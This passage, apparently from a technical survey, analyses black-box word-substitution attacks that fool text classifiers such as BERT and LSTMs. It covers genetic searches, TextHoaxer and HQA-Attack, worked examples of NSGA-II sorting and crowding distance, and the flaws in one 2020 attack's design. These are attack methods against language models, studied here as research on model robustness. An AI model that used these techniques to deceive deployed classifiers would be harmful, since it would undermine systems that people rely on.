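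The genetic search contributes little to the drop in accuracy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *HQA-Attack* that attacks with the same random initialisation leave the model with the same accuracy, because they all fail on any text whose label random synonyms cannot change. The later stages mainly bring the final text closer to the original, and they affect the success rate only by bringing some texts under the 25% limit.

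Some edits are tiny. Changing "Highly watchable stuff" to "Exceedingly watchable stuff" flipped the model's prediction from positive to negative. Other edits are doubtful because they may change the correct label. In one SNLI-style pair, the premise says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the attack changed "ski resorts" in the hypothesis to "skating resorts". The model's answer changed from entailment to neutral, which is arguably correct for the new sentence. In a human check, 96% of the IMDB texts and 92% of the SNLI texts kept their original label.

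The finished texts often fail against other models. A convolutional network still correctly classified 85.0% of the IMDB texts made against BERT, compared with 89.2% of unedited reviews. This makes sense because the search removes every change that isn't needed to cause BERT's error, so the remaining changes fit the weaknesses of that one model. In the same kind of test on SNLI, another model's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 53.0%. Edits like "skating resorts", which change the right answer, could account for part of that drop.

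### How much each stage contributes

Maheshwary and colleagues ran the attack on BERT with and without its last two stages. The cells give the modification rate and semantic similarity.

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation only | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| With restoration | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| With genetic search | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
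| With both | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

On IMDB, restoration lowers the modification rate by 14.1 percentage points, and the genetic search that follows lowers it by another 2.9, for a total of 17.0. Restoration accounts for 83% of the reduction on both IMDB and Yelp, and 76% on SNLI.

Even without a restoration stage, the genetic search restores some original words, because its mutation tries the original word first. The 4.2% it reaches on IMDB therefore does not show how well the search works without restoration. Maheshwary and colleagues found that skipping the restoration stage made the search at least five times slower. They did not test a genetic search that could only exchange one synonym for another, which would have separated the effect of restoration from that of the rest of the search.

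HQA-Attack, which has no population, comes closer to that test. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, it changed 31.0% of the words in its initial texts and 3.3% in its final texts. Without the step that restores original words, the final figure was 17.2%. When Liu and colleagues kept that step but chose randomly among the synonyms that worked, instead of choosing carefully, the figure was 3.9%.

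Similarity on SNLI is an exception. Restoration raises it only from 0.22 to 0.26, and the genetic search then raises it to 0.45. A hypothesis has about eight words, so only one or two changes remain after restoration, and the choice of synonym matters more than the number of changes.

The starting point also mattered, because the later stages could not fully make up for a bad one. When Maheshwary and colleagues let the initialisation use any word in the vocabulary instead of synonyms, the final modification rate rose from 3.1% to 3.7% on IMDB and from 6.7% to 15.3% on Yelp.

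The ablation tests the genetic search only as a whole. It includes no version that omits crossover or uses a population of one, so it cannot show whether the last 2.9 points on IMDB required a population.

### Retraining BERT on the attack's texts

Maheshwary and colleagues also retrained BERT after adding adversarial texts generated from 10% of the IMDB and SNLI training data. Accuracy under a new attack rose by 15% and the modification rate by 10%. If the first figure means percentage points, the retrained model would still classify only about 16% of the IMDB reviews correctly under attack. That is more than the 2018 experiment achieved with its 1,000 added texts, but it is far from an adequate defence.

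### Later attacks and the cost of a population

Maheshwary and colleagues measured accuracy, grammar and how many words were changed, but not the number of queries. Later work took up this omission. In 2022, Ye, Miao and colleagues argued in *TextHoaxer* that real services limit queries and that a genetic algorithm uses too many building a large population. They kept the random start but replaced the population with a single candidate text.

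TextHoaxer represents the candidate by a matrix $P$, whose row $p_i$ is the difference between the embedding vectors of the new and the original word at position $i$. It minimises

$$-\lambda_1\, \mathrm{sim}(x, x') + \lambda_2 \sum_i \lVert p_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \sum_i |\gamma_i|$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the size of the change at position $i$. The second term keeps each substitute close to the original word, and the third pushes small changes to zero, which restores the original word. To find a direction of improvement, the attack shifts all the rows by a small random amount, converts the result back into words and checks whether similarity has risen. If it has, the attack moves $P$ that way. The label again serves only as a constraint. Unlike the 2020 fitness function, this formula penalises the number of changed words, if indirectly, but the attacker must choose the three weights in advance.

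LeapAttack, also from 2022, follows a single text and estimates a gradient from random samples. Liu and colleagues object that inaccurate gradient estimates waste queries too. Their HQA-Attack recalculates the restoration order after restoring each word and continues past words it cannot restore. In the 20-word example, it would have gone on from "tired" to "film". To replace the words that remain changed, it samples five synonyms, takes the best one that still fools the model and uses word vectors to decide where to look next. Liu, Xu and colleagues had already built an attack from simple word swaps of this kind, *SSPAttack*, in 2023.

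Two later attacks kept a population. TextHacker holds only four texts and uses its scores of word importance to choose which words to restore or replace. Yu and colleagues found that a population of one left too many changed words, while more than four used up the query budget before the search had run for long. They also tested parts of the 2020 attack inside their own, against BERT on IMDB with 2,000 queries. Using the 2020 crossover raised TextHacker's modification rate from 3.4% to 3.7%, and using the 2020 mutation raised it to 6.1%, so how the attack edited a text mattered more than how it combined two texts. A smaller population alone did not help the 2020 attack. When Yu and colleagues cut it from 30 texts to four, its success rate fell from 77.0% to 65.3%.

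VIWHard (2025) keeps the genetic algorithm. Chen and colleagues report that it finds the important words without querying the target, by training a model on a local substitute, and that it gets replacements from a masked language model.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) again dropped the population. Its attack changes one random word at a time, then decides whether to query the model with the new text based on the text's similarity, its fluency and how often changes at that position have led to errors. It sometimes accepts a worse text to escape dead ends without a population.

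The evidence that a population is wasteful is less consistent than these papers suggest. Four of them ran or reported the 2020 attack and TextHoaxer against BERT on IMDB, with these modification rates:

| Comparison | Query budget | 2020 genetic attack | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Liu and colleagues (SSPAttack) | same for both | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Liu and colleagues (HQA-Attack) | 1,000 | 5.6% | 5.2% |
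| Guo and colleagues | 1,000 | 18.8% | 8.8% |

The genetic attack changes fewer words in two comparisons and more in the other two. The setups differ. For instance, Yu and colleagues allow only four synonyms per word, and Guo and colleagues count the queries spent on initialisation. Even so, results for the same attack on the same dataset range from 3.4% to 18.8%, so a difference of half a point is weak evidence. The evidence against using a population is strongest when queries are scarce. With 400 queries, Guo and colleagues measured 22.9% for the genetic attack, 14.1% for TextHoaxer and 4.2% for LBA. But LBA differs from the 2020 attack in much more than the lack of a population.

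Other attacks give up the reversal and start from the original text. *LimeAttack* (2023) does so because, it argues, a random start limits both the success rate and the quality of the text. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mask random parts of the text to find a small group of words that is enough to keep the label unchanged, then replace those words. This is another way around the problem of identical labels. Whether a single masked text keeps its label reveals little, but a search can rank by the share of many masked texts that keep it.

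## How NSGA-II selects: non-dominated sorting and crowding distance

Unlike TextHoaxer's three-term score, NSGA-II needs no weights because it never adds its objectives together. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, designed it for any problem with conflicting objectives. It has around 60,000 citations, according to *SPEA2+* (Dang, Opris and Sudholt, 2026). Its many later uses include attacking text classifiers and, in OASIS, choosing sequences of attacks.

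In an attack on text, NSGA-II typically minimises both the probability that the target model assigns to the true label and a measure of how much the text has changed, such as the modification rate. Suppose the target model has two labels, so an attack succeeds once the true label's probability falls below 0.5. A search on a 100-word review holds three parents and has just produced three children, with these invented scores.

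| Text | True-label probability | Modification rate | Fools the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | no |
| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | no |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | yes |
| D | 0.60 | 0.15 | no |
| E | 0.35 | 0.25 | yes |
| F | 0.10 | 0.35 | yes |

Only three of the six can go on to the next generation.

### Sorting texts into fronts

B dominates D because it has a lower probability and fewer changed words. C dominates E for the same reason. In every other pair, each text is better on one objective. For instance, F lowers the probability much further than A but changes seven times as many words.

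No text dominates A, B, C or F, so they make up the first front. This is the search's current estimate of the Pareto front, which a better text could still improve. Once NSGA-II sets these four aside, no remaining text dominates D or E, so they form the second front. A text's rank is the number of its front, and lower is better.

A simple sort compares every text with every other, removes the first front and repeats the process on the rest. In the worst case each front contains a single text, and the work grows as $MN^3$ for $N$ texts and $M$ objectives. Deb and colleagues avoid the repeated comparisons by storing, for each text, the number of texts that dominate it and a list of those it dominates. Texts with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm then goes through their lists and subtracts one from a text's count each time it appears. The texts whose count reaches zero form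 the next front. In the example, D and E both start with a count of one. B's list contains D and C's list contains E, so both counts fall to zero in the same step. With this method the work grows as $MN^2$, but the algorithm uses more memory.

This saving matters little in a text attack. A population of 60 and its 60 children form 7,140 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly without querying the target model. Getting the model's scores for the 60 children takes far longer.

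The modification rate can take only a few values, which limits the size of the first front. Among texts with the same number of changed words, only the one with the lowest probability can be on the first front, unless there are ties. If the search can change at most five words, the first front has at most six distinct points, including the unedited text. A population of 60 must then take most of its members from later fronts or hold many copies. Semantic similarity can take many more values, so it allows longer fronts.

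In the label-only setting, the front can shrink to two points. If the first objective records only whether the label has changed, the label-changing text closest to the original dominates all other label-changing texts, and the unedited text dominates all the rest. NSGA-II then does little more than rank the successful texts by their distance from the original, unless the attacker adds a second measure of distance.

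### Crowding distance

The first front in the example has four texts for three places. NSGA-II breaks the tie by crowding distance, which measures how far apart a text's neighbours on the front are:

$$d(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{f_i(x_i^{+}) - f_i(x_i^{-})}{f_i^{\max} - f_i^{\min}}$$

Here $x_i^{-}$ and $x_i^{+}$ are the texts just below and just above $x$ when the front is sorted by objective $i$. The denominator is the range of that objective on the front, which puts probabilities and modification rates on the same scale. A text at either end of a sorted list has only one neighbour, so NSGA-II assigns it an infinite distance.

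On the first front, probabilities range from 0.10 to 0.80 and modification rates from 0.05 to 0.35. B lies between A and C, and C lies between B and F:

$$d(B) = \frac{0.80 - 0.30}{0.70} + \frac{0.20 - 0.05}{0.30} \approx 1.21$$

$$d(C) = \frac{0.55 - 0.10}{0.70} + \frac{0.35 - 0.10}{0.30} \approx 1.48$$

A and F are endpoints, so they survive. C takes the third place because its part of the front is less crowded, and NSGA-II discards B.

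A larger crowding distance thus means a less crowded position, which is not obvious from the name. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) defines it the other way round, as high when many candidates are nearby. The paper also says that crowding distance maintains diversity, so the error may be only in the description. But a program that followed this definition and still kept the largest values would keep the most crowded texts, and B would beat C. *Butterfly Effect Attack* (Doan, Yüksel and Cheng, 2022), which used NSGA-II against image detectors, correctly states that the less crowded candidate wins.

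### One generation

A full generation for a population of size $N$ runs as follows:

1. **Choosing parents.** NSGA-II draws two texts at random and keeps the one with the lower rank, or the one with the larger crowding distance if their ranks are equal. This is a binary tournament.
2. **Breeding.** Crossover and mutation turn the winners into $N$ children, and the attacker queries the target model for their scores.
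3. **Merging.** The parents and children go into one pool of $2N$ texts, which the algorithm sorts into fronts.
4. **Survival.** Whole fronts enter the next generation, best first, until one no longer fits. From that front, the texts with the largest crowding distances fill the remaining places.

NSGA-II selects each generation from the parents and their children together, so a good text can last for many generations. The 2018 genetic attack, by contrast, carries over only its single best text.

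In a very small population, the tournaments strongly favor the endpoints of a front. After the example's selection, A, C and F all have rank 1, but only C has a finite distance. If each tournament draws two different texts, C always loses and never becomes a parent, although it fools the model with the least change to the text. When the whole population is on one front, the two endpoints together win 38% of the tournaments in a population of ten and about 7% in a population of 60.

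Deb and colleagues tested NSGA-II on nine mathematical problems with two objectives each. It got closer to the true Pareto front than two earlier algorithms on seven of the nine, and had the best spread of solutions on all nine. Each run used a population of 100 for 250 generations, evaluating up to 25,000 candidates. Some of the label-only comparisons allowed 1,000 queries, enough for about ten generations of that size, so these results are weak evidence of how NSGA-II performs under that limit.

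### Texts that fool nothing

A survives only because of its low modification rate, even though the target model still assigns 80% probability to the right label. B is eliminated even though it is close to changing the label.

The unedited text is the extreme case. Its amount of editing is zero, so no edited text can dominate it, and as an endpoint it has infinite crowding distance. Once it is in the population, it stays there. *Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes* (2025) uses the same property to prove that extreme solutions survive. Doan and colleagues deliberately put the unedited image into the first population. Crossover can also bring back the original, as in the earlier toy cases. If the unedited review, with a true-label probability of 0.95, joined the example, the three survivors would be C, F and the unedited review, which is not an attack.

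Still, texts with few changes can be useful parents. A has only five changed words. If a few generations added five more well-chosen changes, the result might have a probability of 0.48 and a modification rate of 0.10, which would fool the model with half as many changes as C. To reach the same point from F, the search would have to undo 25 changes and keep the right ten. With both kinds of text in the population, the search can approach the successful attack with the fewest changes by adding changes to texts like A or undoing changes in texts like F.

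Dang and colleagues give mathematical support for keeping candidates that look inferior. They studied a problem with only two Pareto-optimal solutions, a string of all ones and a string of all zeros. To reach the second solution after finding the first, an algorithm has to keep strings far from the first, even though they are worse on both objectives. NSGA-II can do this efficiently with a small population, provided it removes duplicates. SPEA2, another well-known algorithm, tends to lose the distant strings. On 80-bit strings with populations of up to 25, SPEA2 found both solutions in fewer than 10% of runs, while NSGA-II always did. But the problem was designed to make diversity essential, and an attack on a short review may need it much less.

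An attacker who doesn't want failed texts to take up places in the population can make success a constraint. In Deb and colleagues' version of NSGA-II for constrained problems, any candidate that meets the constraints beats any that does not. Two candidates that meet them are compared by ordinary dominance, and of two that don't, the one with the smaller violation wins. If a text must bring the true-label probability below 0.5, C and F form the first front and E comes next, so these three survive. B, D and A follow in that order, from closest to 0.5 to farthest.

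Under this rule, the ranking depends on probability alone until the search finds its first successful text, because every candidate before then fails the constraint. During that time, the search is an ordinary single-objective attack that ignores how much each candidate changes the text, so its first successes may have many unnecessary changes.

### Weighted sums

A simpler alternative to fronts is to minimise a weighted sum,

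$$p + \lambda m$$

where $p$ is the true-label probability, $m$ the modification rate and $\lambda$ the price of a changed word. In the example, F has the lowest sum if $\lambda$ is below 1.33, C if it is between 1.33 and 2.5, B between 2.5 and 5, and A above 5. An attacker could therefore find the whole first front by trying several weights.

That stops working if the search finds a seventh text, Q, with a probability of 0.45 and a modification rate of 0.18. Q fools the model with 18 changed words, two fewer than C and the fewest of any successful text. No value of $\lambda$ selects Q, even though no other text dominates it. A and B change fewer words but have higher probabilities, while C and F have lower probabilities but change more words.

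To see why, draw a straight line from B to C. At a probability of 0.45, the line has a modification rate of

$$0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.14$$

which is below Q's 0.18. The weighted sum at that point on the line is the same mixture of the sums for B and C, so it can't be lower than both. Q's sum is higher than the sum at that point for any positive $\lambda$, so either B or C always beats it. Even at $\lambda = 2.5$, where Q comes closest, it scores 0.90 against 0.80 for both B and C. If $\lambda$ is zero, only probability matters and F wins.

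*ParetoChat* (2026) calls solutions like Q unsupported and notes that weighted sums can miss them when the candidates are discrete, as texts are. How serious this problem is depends on the shape of the front. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), suitable weights can reach essentially every point of a convex front, which bulges towards the ideal corner where both objectives are low. On a concave front, which bulges away from that corner, they reach only the ends. An attacker seldom knows the shape in advance. Das and Dennis (1997) wrote about this problem in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, when weighted sums were a standard way to trace a Pareto front.

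NSGA-II puts Q on the first front but may still discard it. With Q included, the crowding distances are 0.93 for B, 0.69 for Q and 1.07 for C. Q has the lowest distance because its two neighbours are close, so NSGA-II removes it first if it has to cut the front. Crowding distance favours an even spread and gives no special weight to the 0.5 threshold, which matters most to the attacker.

The remedy is to store every text the attack has queried and choose from the whole record at the end. Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, point out that a final population may contain solutions worse than ones the algorithm discarded earlier. After the algorithm discards B, for example, a new text with a probability of 0.57 and a modification rate of 0.12 could join the first front, even though B was better on both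 objectives. Tang and colleagues therefore kept an external archive of all non-dominated solutions. An attacker can do the same without making extra queries.

A record also helps a weighted-sum attack, because the attacker can still pick Q afterwards if the search happens to query it on its way to C. But the weighted score steers the search away from texts like Q, so it may never find them.

### Hard caps

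The other simple method minimises one objective and caps the other. Many text attacks already do this by lowering the true-label probability under a maximum modification rate. In the example, a cap of 10% selects B, 18% selects Q, 20% selects C and 35% selects F. Unlike a weighted sum, a cap can reach the non-convex parts of a front, as *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) explains. But the attacker would have to guess a cap of 18 or 19 words to get Q.

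Reversing the roles removes the guesswork, because minimising the modification rate among texts with a probability below 0.5 selects Q directly. The 2020 label-only attack works this way, except that it maximises similarity instead of minimising the modification rate. Its weakness is that it needs a successful text to start from.

A single-objective search is enough if the attacker has a fixed limit and only wants to know how often the attack succeeds within that limit. If the attacker wants the successful text with the fewest changes, minimising changes under the success constraint is more direct. Weighted sums suit an attacker who knows how much weight to give a changed word, or who only needs a rough guide for the search and records every query.

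NSGA-II has the clearest advantage when the attacker wants the whole trade-off, such as the success rate at caps of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes the main benefit of population methods as being able to search for the entire front in one run, while single-score methods need about one run per point. However, the queries have to cover the whole front, so an attacker who will use only one text also spends queries on many others.

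### Limits with two objectives

Theorists began to analyse NSGA-II mathematically only around 2022, twenty years after its publication. Most of their results are for bit strings with artificial objectives, and they usually study how long the algorithm takes to find every point on the Pareto front. An attacker doesn't need every point, but several of the weaknesses these theorists found could affect text attacks.

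One weakness is that NSGA-II calculates crowding distances only once per generation, before it removes any texts. If five similar texts lie close together on the front, they may all have small distances, and the algorithm may delete all five, even though the last would no longer be crowded once the others were gone. *A First Runtime Analysis of the NSGA-II on a Multimodal Problem* (2022) reports that this is the main reason the algorithm loses good solutions. Recalculating the distances after each removal fixes the problem. In the example with Q, both methods remove Q and B, so recalculating would not have saved the text the attacker wants.

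Duplicate texts are another problem because they do not dominate each other, so all copies of a good text have the same rank. Surplus copies usually have a crowding distance of zero, so they are removed first when the front is too large for the remaining places in the next population, but they all survive when the whole front fits. Dang and colleagues prove for their two-solution problem that copies of the first solution can take over a small population, after which finding the second takes exponentially long. Since the modification rate keeps fronts short in a text attack, there is good reason to delete duplicates, which also avoids repeated queries.

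Population size matters more in NSGA-II than in many single-objective algorithms. Doerr, Ivan and Krejca (2024), in *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule*, explain that on some problems, doubling the population roughly doubles the number of evaluations needed, because the extra candidates gather in the middle of the front. Their fix breaks ties in rank and crowding distance by preferring candidates whose objective values are rarer in the population. On a simple two-objective problem, SPEA2 reaches an even spread and NSGA-II does not, according to *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025).

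Tang and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about NSGA-II. They compared it with SEMO on four combinatorial problems, including the travelling salesman and knapsack problems. SEMO starts from one random solution, uses only mutation and keeps every non-dominated solution it finds. They scored both algorithms by the size of the region their solutions dominate. With 100 variables and 100,000 evaluations, SEMO scored higher on all four problems, by 2% to 36%. With 5,000 variables, NSGA-II scored higher on two of the three problems they could run.

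A 100-word review is much closer in size to the smaller problems. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, because NSGA-II used crossover and SEMO did not. When Tang and colleagues added crossover to SEMO, its average result on the small travelling salesman problem fell by a fifth, to slightly below NSGA-II's, but it still led on the other three problems. SEMO's advantage on those three may come partly from how it keeps solutions. Studies of attacks that use NSGA-II should compare them with this simpler method before attributing their results to sorting and crowding distance.

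### More than two objectives

An attacker might want to minimise several costs separately, for instance changed words, lost similarity and lost fluency. Each extra objective makes dominance rarer, since a text must be at least as good on all of them. For two random candidates and $M$ independent objectives without ties, the chance that one dominates the other is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^M = 2^{1-M}$$

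If objectives were independent, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other would be 50% for two objectives, 25% for three and 12.5% for four. Real objectives are not independent. The number of changed words and the loss of similarity tend to rise together, so dominance is more common than these figures suggest.

In the original example, suppose D loses less similarity than B, and E loses less than C. With similarity as a third objective, all six texts are on the first front, and sorting no longer distinguishes between them. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which the non-dominated share of the population quickly rose to 100%. Crowding distance alone then determines which texts survive. Up to two texts per objective have infinite distance, so with three objectives a population of six could consist only of endpoints.

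Crowding distance itself becomes unreliable at this stage. With two objectives, sorting a front from the lowest to the highest probability also sorts it from the highest to the lowest cost, so a text has the same neighbours in both lists. With three or more, the lists can have different orders. Zheng and Doerr give an example with four objectives and five candidates:

- (99, 101, 0, 200) and (101, 99, 0, 200)
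- (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99)
- (100, 100, 100, 100)

The last candidate is far from all the others, while the first four form two pairs of near-duplicates. But on each individual objective, the last candidate's value of 100 lies between neighboring values of 99 and 101. Its crowding distance is only $4 \times 2/101$, or about 0.08, so NSGA-II would discard it first and keep both members of each pair.

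Zheng and Doerr also prove that with three or more objectives, NSGA-II can take exponential time to find the full Pareto front of a problem so easy that every candidate is Pareto-optimal. Their proof relies on objectives with few possible values, which leave most candidates with a crowding distance of zero, so the algorithm chooses among them at random. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) extends the result to a second problem. The proofs do not directly apply to score-based attacks, in which probabilities rarely tie. But the five-candidate example needs no ties, so the same mistake can happen in these attacks.

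Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, fix the measure by using all objectives to calculate the distance between two candidates. Their formula raises the isolated candidate's distance from 0.08 to 8. In a set of only five, that candidate can still be removed first, because each of the other four may rank first on one objective, which makes its distance infinite. Zheng and colleagues prove, however, that with a large enough population the repaired algorithm efficiently finds the full front on several test problems, including the easy one on which the original fails. The new distance takes longer to compute, but its running time is of no higher order than that of the sorting. Two other algorithms, NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA, keep the sorting and replace crowding distance. An attacker can also keep to two objectives by choosing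 one undesirable quantity to minimise and capping the rest.

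## NSGA-II applied to text classifiers (2020 to 2025)

In 2018, Khare and colleagues used NSGA-II to attack speech recognition with just two objectives. The first was to keep the distance between the acoustic features of the original and altered audio clips small, so that the clips would sound the same to a person. The second was to increase the edit distance between the system's transcripts of the two clips.

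The attack treated a clip as a list of numbers, 32,000 for two seconds of audio. It created an initial population of 100 by adding random noise to the original clip. Crossover averaged two parents, either equally or with double weight on one, and mutation added noise to about one number in 200. The attack kept the best 30 clips from the parents and children in each generation and ran for up to 50 generations.

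Khare and colleagues also ran the attack with a simpler algorithm, MOGA, which ranks survivors by dominance without crowding distance and chooses parents differently. They tested both algorithms on 100 clips and two speech-recognition systems. They report the results as word error rates, but the figures appear to be the average number of wrong words per clip.

| | Deepspeech | Kaldi |
|---|---|---|
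| Wrong words, original audio | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong words after attack, MOGA | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Wrong words after attack, NSGA-II | 3.7 | 4.68 |
| Words away from a phrase the attacker chose, MOGA | 2.14 | 3.33 |
| Words away from a phrase the attacker chose, NSGA-II | 1.5 | 3.33 |

NSGA-II did better in two of the four comparisons, worse in one and the same in the other. That is little evidence that crowding distance helped.

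Khare and a co-author, Senthil Mani, then helped adapt the approach to text. Like the earlier attack, the new one balanced damage to the model's output against similarity to the input, and had parents and children compete for survival. But averaging and random noise don't work on words, so it needed different crossover and mutation methods.

Applying NSGA-II to text classifiers also required a new way to choose the final result. Khare and colleagues could pick at random among equally ranked final clips because a transcript can be wrong by degrees, so many clips on a Pareto front are at least partial successes. A text classifier's label is either right or wrong, so a text picked at random from the front could easily fail to fool the classifier.

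### How the 2020 attack works

Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, attacked classifiers of movie reviews in the score-based setting. Their attack first uses InferSent, a sentence encoder, to look for important words without querying the target model, but the words it picks out may not be the ones that most affect the classifier's output. A substitute must have a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the original word in both an ordinary word embedding and the counter-fitted one.

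The attack then forms all combinations of original and substitute words and draws 64 of the resulting texts at random. If a short sentence has six replaceable words with one substitute each, there are only $2^6 = 64$ combinations, so the first generation could contain all of them, and only mutation could then produce new texts.

Mathai and colleagues tried three kinds of mutation. The first replaces a word with a near neighbour in the counter-fitted embedding. The second uses a sequence model that they trained to reproduce its input sentence. The model's most probable output is usually the input itself, and its next four usually differ from the input by a word or two. The attack picks one of these five outputs at random. The third kind adds typos to fewer than 10% of the words, either by swapping two adjacent letters or by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

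Crossover picks one point in the text and swaps everything after it between two parents. Take these two edits of the sentence from the earlier toy case:

- A **tedious** plot and terrible acting spoil this film
- A dull plot and terrible acting **mar** this film

If the cut falls after "and", one child gets both edits and the other is the original sentence. Five of the eight possible cuts have this result, and the other three only reproduce the parents. If the two changed words were adjacent, only one of the eight cuts would combine them. With uniform crossover, the chance of combining two edits doesn't depend on the distance between them.

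The attack maximises three objectives:

$$f_1 = |p(x') - p(x)|, \qquad f_2 = \frac{n-k}{n+k}, \qquad f_3 = \cos(e(x'), e(x))$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's predicted probability, $x$ the original text, $x'$ the edited text, and $e$ InferSent's encoding. The second objective, positional word overlap, divides the number of positions where the two texts have the same word by the number of distinct word-and-position pairs across both texts. The formula gives its value when the attack replaces $k$ of $n$ words. Replacing two of 20 words lowers it from 1 to 18/22, or about 0.82.

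The attack chooses parents and survivors by NSGA-II's rules. The search runs until the population stops changing, for at most 60 steps. Each step took 0.5 seconds with the embedding and 3 seconds with the sequence model, so a full run with the sequence model could take three minutes. Mathai and colleagues do not report query counts, but if each step produced 64 new texts, a full run would need about 3,900 queries.

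### Choosing one text at the end

The search returns a population, but the attacker needs one text. Mathai and colleagues choose the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{f_2 \times f_3}{L^{1.2}}$$

where $L$ is a perplexity score from the language model GPT. A low perplexity means that the model finds the wording predictable, which is a rough sign of fluent text.

This formula brings back the weighting that NSGA-II avoids. Its logarithm is a weighted sum:

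$$\log f_2 + \log f_3 - 1.2 \log L$$

The exponent can decide which text wins. Suppose two edits of a 20-word review both fool the classifier, with these invented scores:

| Words changed | Overlap | Similarity | Perplexity score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 0.93 | 6.5 | 0.089 |
| Two | 0.82 | 0.95 | 5.5 | 0.101 |

The text with two changes wins because it is more fluent. With an exponent below about 0.47, the text with one change would win.

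Weighting at this stage does less harm than weighting during the search, because it doesn't steer the search away from any part of the front. An attacker who saved the candidates could also change the exponent later without further queries. However, NSGA-II doesn't select for fluency, so the formula can only be used to pick the most fluent of the surviving texts.

The formula also has no term for the classifier's output. Before applying the formula, the attack must therefore discard texts that don't fool the classifier. Otherwise the unedited text would often be selected, because its overlap and similarity are perfect.

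### Results with and without typos

Mathai and colleagues attacked three LSTM classifiers that read text as characters, as words, or as both using ELMo, an earlier language model. They used test sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short excerpts from movie reviews, and 1,000 full reviews from IMDB. They compared their attack with DeepWordBug, a 2018 attack that misspells words.

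These are the average success rates across the three classifiers:

| Attack | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 43.93% | 18.10% |
| Genetic, embedding only | 39.29% | 22.36% |
| Genetic, sequence model only | 50.29% | 27.04% |
| Genetic, embedding and typos | 63.27% | 35.00% |
| Genetic, sequence model and typos | 65.67% | 36.45% |

The full attack beats DeepWordBug by about 22 percentage points on SST and 18 on IMDB. Without typos, the lead shrinks to six points on SST and nine on IMDB. Typos therefore account for about 70% of the lead on SST and half on IMDB. With the embedding alone, the genetic attack does worse than DeepWordBug on SST.

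The typo version's search for good word substitutions is also more limited, because it splits the population into two groups of 32 that never interbreed and adds typos to only one of them. Its higher success rate therefore suggests that the kinds of edit an attack allows matter more than having 64 texts in one population.

Mathai and colleagues note that word-based models treat a misspelt word as unknown. A typo can therefore hide an important word from the classifier while people can still read it. On IMDB, typos raised the attack's success rate by 19 points against the word-based LSTM, but by less than five against each of the other two classifiers. On SST, however, typos helped most against the classifier that used ELMo.

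The sequence model, by contrast, added only 2.4 points on SST and 1.5 on IMDB once typos were available. Some of its contribution without typos may come from looser substitutions. One successful attack on an IMDB review changed "comprehend" to "scavenge". Other edits were much closer in meaning, such as changing "story" to "tale" in a negative SST review, which the classifier then labelled positive.

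It is unclear which texts the success rates cover. Accuracy after the attack always equals 100% minus the success rate, which makes sense if both figures cover only texts that the classifier got right before the attack. If they cover all texts, the success rate includes errors that the classifier was already making. Correcting for that would lower the full attack's averages to about 58% on SST and 29% on IMDB, and DeepWordBug's to 31% and 9%, so the genetic attack would still be ahead.

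#### Fewer changes, but less transfer

The genetic attack changed an average of 2.1 words in an SST text, compared with 5.9 for DeepWordBug. On IMDB the averages were 12.6 and 19.7. Average word overlap was 0.747 on SST and 0.832 on IMDB, which corresponds to modification rates of roughly 14% and 9%.

DeepWordBug changed nearly the same number of words for all three classifiers, 5.86 to 5.93 on SST and 19.62 to 19.79 on IMDB. It may have changed a roughly fixed number of words even when fewer would have been enough. If so, the comparison supports looking for unnecessary changes, but a simple attack could do that too.

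DeepWordBug's texts fooled classifiers other than the one they were made for more often than the genetic attack's texts did. Averaged over all pairs of classifiers, the rates were 44% versus 34% on SST and 40% versus 31% on IMDB. Mathai and colleagues attribute this to DeepWordBug's many typos, which several classifiers may treat as unknown words. Like the genetic attack, the label-only attack of 2020 was weak at fooling other classifiers, since its few remaining edits were tailored to one model.

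### Problems with the design

The first objective, $f_1$, rewards any change in the predicted probability, even one in the wrong direction. Suppose the classifier gives a negative review a 60% probability of being negative. One edit lowers this to 45%, a change of 15 points, and fools the classifier. Another raises it to 90%, a change of 30 points. If both edits have the same overlap and similarity, the second dominates the first even though it fails to fool the classifier.

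The problem is worst for texts about which the classifier is unsure. With two labels and a true-label probability of $p$, a successful edit must lower the probability by more than $p - 0.5$, while an edit in the wrong direction can raise it by at most $1 - p$. A failed edit can therefore outrank a barely successful one only when

$$1 - p > p - 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.75$$

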